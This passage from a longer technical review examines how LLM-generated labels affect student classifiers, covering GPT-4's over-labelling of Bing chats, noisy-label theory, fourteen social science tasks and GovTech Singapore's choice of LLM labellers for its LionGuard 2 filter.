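For these kappas, two sets of labels agree only if they are identical, which is a strict test with 25 domains. If two annotators agree on each domain 97% of the time, independently of the other domains, their sets are identical for 0.97²⁵ = 47% of conversations. At 91.5% per domain, this falls to 11%, which is how often GPT-4's domains matched the gold labels exactly (44 of 400 conversations). So GPT-4 could have been right in more than 90% of its yes-or-no decisions about individual domains and still have a kappa near 0.1.

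However, Wan and colleagues found that when GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, it usually erred by applying labels too liberally, tending to include every relevant category.

Some of GPT-4's extra labels may be correct ones that the annotators missed. If the majority vote went label by label, a domain entered the gold set only when at least two of the three annotators added it. Suppose each annotator independently notices a valid minor topic 40% of the time. The topic then enters the gold set in 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35% of cases. In the other 65%, the correct label counts as an error if GPT-4 adds it.

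*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at the language-learning company Duolingo. Language experts had labeled short sentences for what each revealed about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The team used an LLM to help clarify the guidelines and pick out doubtful cases, which people then relabeled. For the speaker's gender, the kappa between old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The team had chosen many of the sentences because the LLM disagreed with the old labels, so agreement across the whole collection was probably much better. They still found LLMs useful for spotting cases that annotators had overlooked.

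The number of labels an LLM assigns also depends on the prompt. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found that Llama 3 models pick labels one at a time, usually with nearly all the probability on a single label at each step. The probabilities gave little sign of when a model was about to stop. The share of texts that received several labels roughly followed the share of prompt examples that had several, so an operator may be able to make a teacher assign fewer labels by including a smaller share of such examples.

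Another option is to ask about each label separately. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to match Bing Copilot conversations from 2024 to 332 work activities. GPT-4o answered yes or no for each activity, with 20 activities per prompt because longer lists made its answers less accurate. On 100 test conversations, kappa averaged about 0.51 between two annotators and 0.40 between GPT-4o and an annotator, so GPT-4o came fairly close to human agreement. These kappas measure agreement on each yes-or-no decision and aren't comparable with Wan and colleagues' exact-match figures.

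More recent work still finds that LLMs over-label chats in some categories. In *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used an LLM to sort donated ChatGPT conversations into asking, doing and expressing. On 194 conversations that one author had labelled by hand, "expressing" had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35, so about 65% of the LLM's "expressing" labels were wrong. Many of the mislabelled conversations contained some personal disclosure alongside a practical request. Each conversation could have only one label, so the LLM was choosing "expressing" instead of the correct label, not adding it as an extra.

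The bias can also go the other way. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compares four LLMs with human annotators on 500 Bengali social media posts. The annotators labeled 291 posts "other", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each gave that label to between 390 and 441. Claude gave it to only 169. An operator has to measure the direction of the bias for its particular teacher and set of categories.

### Precision against recall

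The table compares GPT-4 and the three students trained on ada-002 embeddings, all scored against the human gold labels. "Exact match" is the share of conversations for which the whole set of labels was right.

| Classifier | Exact match | Micro precision | Macro precision | Micro recall | Macro recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: GPT-4 | 0.320 | 0.518 | 0.613 | 0.743 | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.537 |
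| Intent: logistic regression | 0.388 | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.736 | 0.607 | 0.645 | 0.537 |
| Intent: LightGBM | 0.380 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.669 | 0.486 | 0.626 | 0.456 |
| Intent: neural network | 0.418 | 0.599 | 0.626 | 0.657 | 0.513 | 0.627 | 0.499 |
| Domain: GPT-4 | 0.110 | 0.442 | 0.565 | 0.753 | 0.687 | 0.557 | 0.576 |
| Domain: logistic regression | 0.188 | 0.493 | 0.644 | 0.732 | 0.624 | 0.589 | 0.585 |
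| Domain: LightGBM | 0.182 | 0.469 | 0.621 | 0.576 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.452 |
| Domain: neural network | 0.242 | 0.532 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.490 | 0.575 | 0.509 |

All twelve students, including those using Instructor-XL embeddings, had higher micro precision and lower micro recall than GPT-4. Nine also had a higher micro-F1.

All twelve also beat GPT-4 on exact matches, and on domain the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Logistic regression got the whole set of domains right in 75 conversations, while GPT-4 did so in 44. The gap is 7.8 percentage points, and the margin of error would be 5.3 points even if the two never succeeded on the same conversation.

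Counts make the trade-off easier to judge. For every 100 true labels, a classifier with precision P and recall R finds 100R of them and adds 100R(1 − P)/P false ones. On domain, this gives:

| Classifier | True labels found | False labels added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75 | 95 |
| Logistic regression | 73 | 75 |
| Neural network | 62 or 63 | 55 |
| LightGBM | 58 | 65 |

Logistic regression adds 20 fewer false labels than GPT-4 but misses two more true ones. The neural network adds 20 fewer false labels than logistic regression but misses about 11 more true ones. GPT-4 is therefore the best choice only if missing a true label is more than about nine times as bad as adding a false one. The neural network is best if missing a true label is less than about twice as bad, and logistic regression is best in between. The figure of nine is very rough because it rests on a difference of two labels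 per hundred in a small test. LightGBM finds fewer true labels than the neural network and adds more false ones, so there is no reason to choose it.

A team that wants people to review every conversation about health might accept GPT-4's false labels, since the reviewers can discard them. If a label triggers an automatic action, such as a legal notice, the neural network would annoy fewer users with mistaken notices. The neural network would also distort a chart of topics less, because it assigns about 118 labels for every 100 true ones, compared with GPT-4's 170. Logistic regression suits an archive search, where missing a conversation is worse than returning an irrelevant one, but too many irrelevant results would waste readers' time.

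### Rare categories lose the most

Micro recall on domain falls 18 points, from 0.753 with GPT-4 to 0.576 with LightGBM. Macro recall falls 25 points, from 0.687 to 0.440. Macro recall weights all 25 domains equally, so its larger fall means that recall dropped more on the rarer domains. All twelve students show the same pattern, though it is mild for logistic regression on ada-002, where micro recall falls two points and macro recall falls six.

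The students nevertheless had higher macro precision on domain than GPT-4 in every case. They seldom assigned a rare domain, but when they did, they were right more often than GPT-4. An operator who needs the rare domains could lower the thresholds for those domains separately.

GPT-4 was also more liberal in some categories than in others. Its macro-F1 on intent, 0.537, is lower than both its macro precision and macro recall. F1 always lies between precision and recall within a category, so this can happen only if GPT-4 had higher recall than precision on some intents and the reverse on others.

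### When the teacher errs at random

A student can score higher than the teacher whose labels it is trained on. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) analyses what a classifier learns from faulty labels. For a single label, such as health, let η(x) be the probability that the label truly applies to a conversation with embedding x. Let a be the teacher's false-positive rate and b its miss rate, the share of true cases it leaves unlabelled.

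The teacher can assign the label correctly, with probability (1 − b)η(x), or wrongly, with probability a(1 − η(x)). The total is

s(x) = a + (1 − a − b)η(x)

A flexible student with enough examples learns s(x), the probability that the teacher would assign the label. If a + b is less than 1, s(x) rises whenever η(x) does, so the student ranks conversations in the right order even though many of its training labels were wrong. A threshold of a + (1 − a − b)/2 on the student's output assigns the label whenever it is more likely than not to apply.

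For example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 conversations are about health and the text always makes clear which ones. The teacher has a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a miss rate of 0.25. It finds 75 of the health conversations and wrongly labels 90 others as health, so its recall is 0.75 and its precision is 75/165 = 0.45, much like GPT-4's on Bing domains. The student learns a score of 0.10 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.75 for health conversations and 0.10 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all 1,000 correctly. It agrees with the teacher on only 88.5% of them, because the teacher mislabeled the other 115.

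The threshold matters more when the text is ambiguous. If a conversation has a 60% chance of being about health, the student's score is 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.49, and a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly leave it unlabelled. The right threshold here is 0.425. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies this theory to particle astronomy and states that finding the threshold is the only difficulty such random errors create. An operator can choose the threshold using a small set of human labels.

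In practice, a rare label may also have too few examples for the errors to average out. Logistic regression can't match s(x) exactly either, because its probabilities run from 0 to 1 while s(x) runs from a to 1 − b. Menon and colleagues cite an older proof that random errors can reduce linear classifiers of this kind to little better than guessing. The proof relies on specially constructed data, and the Bing student classifiers clearly did much better than guessing.

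*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ambiguous texts and random variation in an LLM's output among the causes of random error. Wan and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, which removes most of that variation. GPT-4's errors could still be random for the student, as long as nothing in the embedding predicts them.

### When the errors depend on the text

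If the teacher is more likely to err on some conversations than on others, a and b become functions of x:

s(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x))η(x)

The teacher again produces 75 correct health labels, 25 random misses and 90 false labels, but the false labels now fall on conversations about fitness. The student therefore learns the pattern of errors along with the category. The table shows the result for a student with a threshold of 0.5, assuming that the embedding separates fitness from other subjects.

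| Where the 90 false labels fall | Student's score there | Student's false labels | Student's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all 900 other conversations | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40% of 225 fitness conversations | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% of 150 fitness conversations | 0.60 | 150 | 0.40 |
| All of 90 fitness conversations | 1.00 | 90 | 0.53 |

In effect, the student applies a label when the teacher applies it to more than half of similar conversations. If the teacher mislabels 40% of fitness conversations as health, the student mislabels none of them, but at 60% it mislabels them all. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove these false labels and keep the true health conversations, which score 0.75. But if the teacher mislabels every fitness conversation, they score higher than the true health conversations, so any threshold that removes the false labels also removes the true ones.

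*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. A simple classifier might correct its teacher this way if the mislabelled conversations are scattered among correctly labelled ones in the embedding.

Text-dependent errors also make it harder to use any threshold other than 0.5. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to err in either direction, at a rate f that varies from text to text but stays below one half. Menon and colleagues prove that a threshold of 0.5 on the student still gives the right decisions. But to catch every text with at least a 30% chance of being about health, the operator would need a threshold of 0.3 + 0.4f. That is 0.34 where f is 0.1 and 0.42 where f is 0.3, so no single threshold works for all texts. The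 same problem affects F1, because the threshold that gives the best F1 is usually not 0.5.

Experiments on other kinds of text suggest that LLMs make many errors of this kind. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared LLM labels with artificially corrupted ones on a task about how words in a sentence relate. About half the labels in each set were wrong. The LLMs' mistakes reflected relationships between the categories, and three LLMs made similar mistakes.

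Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, fine-tuned small text models on labels from two small Qwen2.5 LLMs. On offensive tweets, macro-F1 was 0.75 with gold training labels and 0.57 with labels from the larger of the two teachers. Teacher and student both did badly on the rare classes, and adding more teacher labels soon stopped helping. Lu and Smith explain the plateau by splitting the student's error into two parts:

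error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. P is the true probabilities of the labels, P_S is the teacher's, P̂ is the student's, and E is the average over possible training samples. More teacher labels shrink only the right-hand term. The student can still make good decisions, because the formula is about probabilities. In the random example, the student's score for health conversations stays at 0.75 instead of 1 however many labels it trains on, yet it labels every conversation correctly. If accuracy levels off well below what gold labels allow, the cause is more likely to be errors that depend on the text, or a badly placed threshold.

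Random errors seem to do less harm. Pangakis and Wolken removed the training labels that GPT-4 had not given consistently over repeated runs, about 250 of 1,250 per task. The average F1 of their student models, which were small fine-tuned text models, fell by only 0.004.

### Why the Bing students outscored GPT-4

Wan and colleagues didn't test why their students outperformed GPT-4, so any explanation is tentative. Averaging out random errors could account for part of it. Logistic regression assigned 13% fewer domain labels than GPT-4. If it had dropped 13% of GPT-4's labels at random, it would have found 66 true labels per hundred and added 83 false ones. It found 73 and added 75, so on balance it left out wrong labels.

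Random errors are probably not the main problem with GPT-4's labels. If they were, a classifier trained on about 28,900 labelled examples should have avoided most of the false labels, at least in the common domains. Logistic regression still added 75 false labels, compared with GPT-4's 95. Either it learned most of GPT-4's over-labelling as part of the categories, or many of the "false" labels were valid ones that the annotators had left out.

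GPT-4's false labels must also fall disproportionately in the common domains. If GPT-4 had added them at the same rate everywhere, precision would have been lowest in the rare domains, which have few true labels to offset the false ones, and macro precision would have been lower than micro precision. Macro precision was actually higher (0.565 against 0.442). The false labels could still be random within each domain.

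The student could make some of the same gains just by applying a stricter threshold, without correcting any errors. GPT-4 names every domain that seems relevant, but a student with the usual threshold of 0.5 assigns a domain only if GPT-4 would name it for most similar conversations. Wan and colleagues don't say what thresholds they used. They could have checked for this by lowering the threshold for logistic regression until it assigned as many labels as GPT-4, then seeing whether it found more of the true ones.

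The neural network and LightGBM probably also gained exact matches by rarely assigning uncommon domains. Suppose a domain applies to 1% of conversations, and GPT-4 assigns it to 2% and finds three-quarters of the true cases. GPT-4 then misses the domain in 0.25% of conversations and wrongly assigns it in 1.25%, for a total error of 1.5%. A student that never assigns the domain is wrong in only 1%, so it gets more exact matches than GPT-4 even though it finds none of the true cases. This explanation fits the low macro recall of both classifiers, but it is weaker for logistic regression, which kept most of GPT-4's macro recall and had a slightly higher macro-F1 on domain.

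Before training a student, an operator can check whether the LLM's errors depend on the text. Lu and Smith suggest fitting a simple regression to the embeddings of a small human-labelled set to predict where the LLM's labels are wrong. If the predictions are accurate on other human-labelled conversations, the student could learn the same errors, and the operator should correct the LLM's prompt first. If they aren't, the errors may be random, or the human-labelled set may be too small to reveal a pattern.

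## Fourteen social science tasks: training on GPT-4's labels or on human labels

The Bing study had human labels for only 400 conversations, which was enough to test its students but not to train one. It therefore couldn't measure how much worse a student performs when trained on GPT-4's labels instead of human labels. Pangakis and Wolken made that comparison on 14 tasks from published social science. They used speeches, social media posts, headlines and party manifestos rather than chats. Their students are fine-tuned models of the BERT family, while the Bing students are classifiers on a fixed embedding.

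### The same texts with two sets of labels

The fourteen tasks come from five studies, and Pangakis and Wolken treated each task as a separate yes-or-no question. Four tasks are about whether a speech in the US Congress concerns immigration and whether its tone is favourable, hostile or neutral. Another four are about whether a headline or post refers to a group defined by race, gender, religion or politics. Three are about whether a sentence in a party manifesto concerns the past, present or future, and one is about whether a tweet criticises an academic paper. The last two involve detecting fear speech and hate speech. Crowdworkers supplied the original labels for six tasks, experts for four and research assistants for four.

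GPT-4's training data may include the answers to popular public benchmarks, which would make it look like a better annotator than it is on new material. All five datasets here are in password-protected archives, so the training data may include some of the speeches and tweets, but not the labels researchers gave them.

GPT-4 first labelled 250 texts per task, and the researchers compared its labels with human labels and revised the prompt. The revisions usually raised accuracy and F1 a little, though recall fell more often than it rose. GPT-4 then labelled 1,000 more texts, and the researchers fine-tuned BERT and two variants, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, on those labels. They scored each model on another 1,000 texts with human labels. People had also labelled the training texts, so the researchers could train the same models on human labels for the same texts. They also trained each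 model on just 250 human labels.

### Similar F1 scores, opposite errors

These are the medians over the 14 tasks:

| Classifier | Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 1,000 human | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 250 human | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| DistilBERT | 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
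| DistilBERT | 1,000 human | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 human | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

On F1, BERT trained on GPT-4's labels matches GPT-4 and comes within 0.04 of BERT trained on human labels. Pangakis and Wolken conclude that the two kinds of label perform comparably. However, BERT trained on GPT-4's labels keeps GPT-4's low precision and most of its high recall, while BERT trained on human labels has higher precision and lower recall.

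F1 can hide this because it depends on only three counts:

F1 = 2 × found / (true + assigned)

"True" is the number of texts that belong to the category, "assigned" is the number the student puts in it, and "found" is the number in both. In a category with 100 true texts, a student with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.74 finds 74 of them and assigns 148 texts in total, so its F1 is 148/248 = 0.60. A student with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.54 finds 54 and assigns 76, so its F1 is 108/176 = 0.61. The first student finds 20 more true texts but wrongly assigns 52 more. It would also overestimate the category's size by about half, while the second would underestimate it by about a quarter. These counts are only illustrative, because the median precision and median recall may come from different tasks. Pangakis and Wolken suggest using GPT-4's labels where recall matters more than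 precision.

Checking GPT-4's prompt took 250 human labels per task, the same number used to train the BERT model in the row for 250 human labels. For the same human effort, training on GPT-4's labels gave a median F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for training on the human labels. The gap is partly because many of the categories are rare. Judging by the test recalls, only 26 of the 1,000 test texts referred to race, so a training set of 250 would contain six or seven examples. None of the three models trained on 250 human labels found any of the references to race.

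### What the medians hide

Results vary far more across tasks than a reader would expect from the medians. The table gives BERT's F1 on each task, starting with the largest drop from training on GPT-4's labels instead of human labels.

| Task | GPT-4 | BERT on GPT-4's labels | BERT on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to a political group | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Criticises an academic paper | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
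| Fear and hate speech, commoner category | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Refers to a religious group | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Refers to gender or sexuality | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| About the past | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| About the present | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Concerns immigration | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Hostile to immigration | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| About the future | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Favourable to immigration | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
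| Neutral on immigration | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Fear and hate speech, rarer category | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Refers to race or ethnicity | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Training BERT on GPT-4's labels instead of human labels lowered its F1 by 0.06 on average, but by at least 0.20 on three tasks. The worst result was on identifying references to political groups. For every 100 true references, BERT trained on GPT-4's labels found 82 and added about 300 false ones. GPT-4 itself found 79 and added about 180, so BERT over-labelled even more than GPT-4 did. BERT trained on human labels found 54 and added 22. On criticism of academic papers, using GPT-4's labels lowered BERT's precision from 0.76 to 0.35 and raised its recall by only two points.

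A student model's low score isn't always caused by its teacher's labels. BERT did badly on favourable and neutral speeches whether it was trained on GPT-4's labels or on human labels, so better LLM labels would probably not have helped much. Without a human-trained student for comparison, an operator could easily have attributed the low scores to GPT-4's labels.

The rarer of the two speech categories had only four positive texts in the test set. The model trained on GPT-4's labels identified one of them and produced more than 50 false positives. BERT trained on human labels never assigned the category, and its accuracy rounded to 1.00. Neither result is much evidence about which labels are better.

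GPT-4's over-labelling seems to have helped RoBERTa learn to find references to race. RoBERTa found 22 of the 26 references in the test set when trained on GPT-4's labels, but none when trained on 1,000 human labels. GPT-4 itself found 24 with a precision of 0.41, so it labelled almost 60 texts as references to race. If it did the same on the training texts, its labels gave RoBERTa about twice as many positive examples as human labels would have, and many of the wrong ones were presumably about something similar.

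RoBERTa also failed once with GPT-4's labels, scoring zero on sentences about the past. BERT reached 0.79 with the same labels, so the fault must lie in RoBERTa's training run. Lu and Smith, who trained each student five times, found that training is less stable with teacher labels. In their test on political manifestos, students trained on gold labels gave the same answer in all five runs for 82% of texts, compared with 30% for students trained on labels from the larger of their two teachers. A student trained once on an LLM's labels may therefore be unusually good or bad by chance, so an operator should train several before judging the labels.

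### Doubtful labels and a changing teacher

Pangakis and Wolken discarded the labels that GPT-4 changed between repeated runs. The remaining labels, about 85% of the total, were 19% more accurate than the discarded ones, but BERT's average F1 barely changed. On individual tasks, the change ranged from −0.066 to +0.036.

One explanation is that the cleaning removed about a fifth of the training set, and the removed texts were the borderline ones that help a student model learn where a category ends. Labeling a text repeatedly also can't reveal a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time. On political groups, BERT's F1 stayed at 0.34 after the cleaning, so GPT-4 was probably consistent in most of the labels that lowered BERT's score.

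Correcting doubtful labels may work better than deleting them. Lu and Smith prompted their teacher several times per text, with different examples each time, and used a human label wherever its answer changed. Macro-F1 on the manifestos rose from 0.61 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 they got with gold labels throughout. On offensive tweets, the method recovered all but about one point of the loss. It requires several teacher calls per text, and the more answers change, the more texts people have to label.

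A commercial teacher can also change while its name stays the same. Some researchers had reported that GPT-4 was getting worse during 2023, so Pangakis and Wolken had it label the tasks in April and again in November. Average accuracy rose by 0.007 and F1 by 0.022, with no sign of a decline. Individual labels can still change when the averages are stable, because two sets of labels that are each 88% accurate can differ on up to 24% of texts if their mistakes never coincide. An operator who adds new teacher labels to an old training set should first have the teacher relabel some of the old texts and count how many answers change.

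### Newer teachers

In experiments, later LLMs still often over-label, but this depends heavily on the prompt. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained four BERT-type models to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. The LLM labels came from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters. The main prompt asked whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. The researchers had designed this format for their human annotators, whose agreement (kappa) was only 0.18 when they answered a single question.

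The table compares the sources of labels. The second column covers the same 5,000 comments for every source. The last two columns give the range across the four students.

| Source of training labels | Comments labelled hostile | Macro-F1 with 3,800 labels | False positives per false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 22.8% | 0.725–0.740 | 1.9–2.7 |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 0.724–0.760 | 1.9–2.4 |
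| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 0.703–0.710 | 2.8–3.7 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 0.692–0.724 | 2.8–3.4 |

When GPT-5.2 was asked two questions, students trained on its labels did about as well as students trained on human labels, with a similar balance of errors. Both GPT-5.2 and its students labelled far too many comments hostile when it was asked only one question. Hakimi and colleagues found that the single question led GPT-5.2 to flag comments that merely combined talk of immigration with a negative tone, such as complaints about welfare policy. GPT-4 similarly tended to treat any mention of a foreign country as a reference to immigration.

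For the human training labels in this experiment, a single crowdworker labelled each comment, and pairs of crowdworkers agreed with an average kappa of only 0.47. The test labels were majority votes of three to six people. Majority votes would probably have made better training labels too, but they would have cost at least three times as much.

The students trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 39% of their errors had a predicted probability above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for students trained on human labels. If an operator sends only low-confidence cases to a reviewer, more of the LLM-trained students' errors will go unreviewed. However, these students had 24,774 training labels instead of 3,800, which may explain some of the extra confidence.

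Precision also fell in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, a 2026 study by Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues. They fine-tuned four BERT-type models to recognise tweets about concrete threats, using either 1,497 human labels or 11,451 labels from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. With Llama's labels, precision was 1.5 to 6.1 points lower and F1 was 1.1 to 2.3 points lower, while recall changed by less than two points in either direction. The F1 gap grew to about three points when the numbers of labels were equal, so the larger number of Llama labels had partly made up for their lower quality. The researchers excluded the 103 tweets on which their two annotators disagreed, which made the test easier than real traffic.

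The direction of the bias depended on the teacher. On 400 of these tweets, Llama had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.94, while GPT-4o mini, given the same prompt, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.79. An operator who switched from Llama to GPT-4o mini would probably get students that miss more threats and raise fewer false alarms, even with the same category definition.

The texts closest to chat are the patient questions in Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*. The student models judged whether a doctor's reply should express warmth or concern, and whether it should show an understanding of the patient's feelings or situation. RoBERTa trained on roughly 700 human labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the first task and 0.87 on the second. Trained on 8,000 labels from GPT-4o, it reached 0.85 and 0.77. A much simpler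 model, a logistic regression on word and phrase frequencies, scored 0.84 and 0.80 when trained on the human labels, about as well as RoBERTa did with GPT-4o's. The human labels had an advantage because both the training and test sets included only questions on which the two annotators agreed.

### Why the Bing students were more precise than their teacher

All 12 Bing students had higher micro precision than GPT-4 when they could assign several labels. On the 14 social science tasks, BERT trained on GPT-4's labels was more precise than GPT-4 on five and less precise on the other nine.

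Some of this contrast comes from how the studies summarize their results. Common categories dominate micro precision, whereas a median over tasks gives rare categories equal weight. When each intent is weighted equally, logistic regression on ada-002 embeddings was slightly less precise than GPT-4 on the Bing conversations too. For domain labels, though, the Bing students were more precise than GPT-4 by either measure.

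They also had about 28,900 training conversations, compared with 1,000 texts per task here, so GPT-4's random errors had more chance to average out. But larger training sets haven't prevented over-labelling elsewhere. Hakimi and colleagues' student models, trained on 24,774 labels from the single-question prompt, still made about three false positives for every false negative. *MUSES* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter student LLM trained on about 105,000 GPT-5.4-mini labels to recognise citations that shaped a paper's ideas. Its recall against human labels was 0.93 and its precision 0.63, on a test set in which such citations were deliberately overrepresented. Its precision would probably be lower in ordinary papers.

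A more promising explanation is that fine-tuned models can copy a teacher's mistakes more closely than logistic regression on an embedding can. Fine-tuning passes over the same 1,000 texts up to six times, so a model as large as BERT can memorise individual wrong labels. Logistic regression has far fewer weights and often cannot fit an isolated mistake. In an additional test by Pangakis and Wolken, the largest student, Mistral-7B, scored lower with GPT-4's labels than with human ones by a median of 0.12 in F1, a much bigger gap than BERT's. That fits the explanation, although Mistral-7B may simply have benefited more from the human labels. Training a logistic regression on embeddings of the same texts, once with each set of labels, would test the explanation directly.

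Differences in how the researchers tuned their student models may also have contributed. Pangakis and Wolken chose training settings by F1, which rewards finding rare cases even when that adds some false positives. The Bing team tuned for accuracy, which favours leaving out a doubtful label.

Raising the threshold may recover some of the lost precision. Pangakis and Wolken plotted precision against recall at every threshold and found only a small difference in the area under the curve between students trained on GPT-4's labels and students trained on human labels. This means the two kinds of student ranked texts almost equally well, but the curves pool all 14 tasks, so poor ranking on some of them might not show. When Hakimi and colleagues tuned thresholds on human labels, the thresholds were 0.55 to 0.65 for students trained on the single-question prompt's labels and 0.47 to 0.56 for those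 trained on the two-question prompt's labels.

### Mistakes in the human labels

Pangakis and Wolken caution that human annotators also make mistakes, and that several can make the same one. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may therefore be correct labels that people missed. Pangakis and Wolken don't consider this a serious problem for their comparison, because they test every model against the same faulty labels.

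That argument works for comparing BERT with DistilBERT, but less well for comparing sources of labels. The same annotation projects supplied both the human training labels and the test labels, so a student trained on human labels can learn the annotators' habits and score higher for repeating them. Suppose annotators never assign a label wrongly but overlook 30% of the texts that deserve it. A perfect classifier tested against their labels would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.70, while a student that had learned to overlook the same texts would have a higher measured precision.

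People overlook a lot when they label in bulk. When Gao and colleagues scored Duolingo's routine annotations against corrected ones, precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5. The comparison covered only sentences chosen because an LLM had disagreed with the annotators.

However, omissions by the crowdworkers can't explain GPT-4's worst results. For all of GPT-4's extra references to political groups to be correct, the crowdworkers would have had to miss about three-quarters of the true ones.

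In the experiments that rechecked disagreements between human and model labels, the results varied by subject. Randhawa and colleagues reviewed 25 patient questions that only GPT-4o had labelled as needing an emotional response because of serious symptoms. GPT-4o was right in 40% of them, often where the annotators, who had no medical training, hadn't recognised how serious a condition was. It was wrong in 44%, and the rest were debatable. For the TikTok comments, an expert who hadn't seen the earlier labels judged 120 comments and agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88% and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 cases where the expert and Qwen3.5 disagreed, Qwen3.5 had labelled the comment hostile and the expert had not.

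Before deciding that a student has low precision, an operator can run the same kind of check by having someone who knows the subject relabel a sample of the student's supposed false positives. That person should not see the existing labels first. Gao and colleagues showed annotators the LLM's answer only after they had recorded their own, so that it could not sway them.

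## Singapore's government filter: the choice of embedding

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, compared six LLMs and chose three to label the training data for its safety filter, whereas Pangakis and Wolken trained their students on the labels of a single LLM. The filter, described in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), is an embedding classifier like the Bing students. It screens both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, and it runs on AI Guardian, GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* platform for government services.

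GovTech wanted its own filter because Singaporeans mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in a local creole called Singlish. Threatening to jump onto the metro track, for example, is a common way to express frustration there. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the filters it tested treated this as a serious sign of self-harm.

The filter covers hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct, and the definitions follow local rules. GovTech took eight protected traits from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Sexuality is not one of them, so an attack on someone's sexuality counts as an insult rather than hate.

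### Choosing three labellers

Six people fluent in Singlish and the six LLMs labelled the same 50 texts. GovTech used the Alt-Test to compare their labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed this test for deciding whether an LLM can stand in for a human annotator. It needs no gold labels. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the LLM or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators.

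For annotator j, let ρ_LLM be the share of texts on which the LLM agrees with the others at least as well as j does. Let ρ_j be the share on which j agrees with them at least as well as the LLM does. A tie counts towards both. The LLM wins against j if a t-test shows that

ρ_j − ρ_LLM < ε

where ε is an allowance for the LLM being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 when the humans are crowdworkers and 0.2 when they are experts. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

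If the LLM agrees better with the other annotators on 10% of texts, the annotator does on 20%, and they tie on the remaining 70%, then ρ_LLM is 0.8 and ρ_j is 0.9. The gap of 0.1 is within the 0.2 allowed for experts, so an LLM can pass while being somewhat worse than the person it replaces. The gap would be significantly below 0.2 with 100 texts (p ≈ 0.03) but not with 50 (p ≈ 0.10), and correcting for multiple tests could make the 100-text result non-significant too.

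Chua and colleagues compared the LLMs by their average ρ_LLM over the six annotators, and chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This average works for ranking LLMs, but it overstates how well each one does because every tie counts in the LLM's favour. In the example it is 0.8, although the human did better. The three LLMs also had kappas of 0.68 to 0.72 with the human consensus. These kappas are probably a little too high, because they come from the same 50 texts that GovTech used to choose the LLMs.

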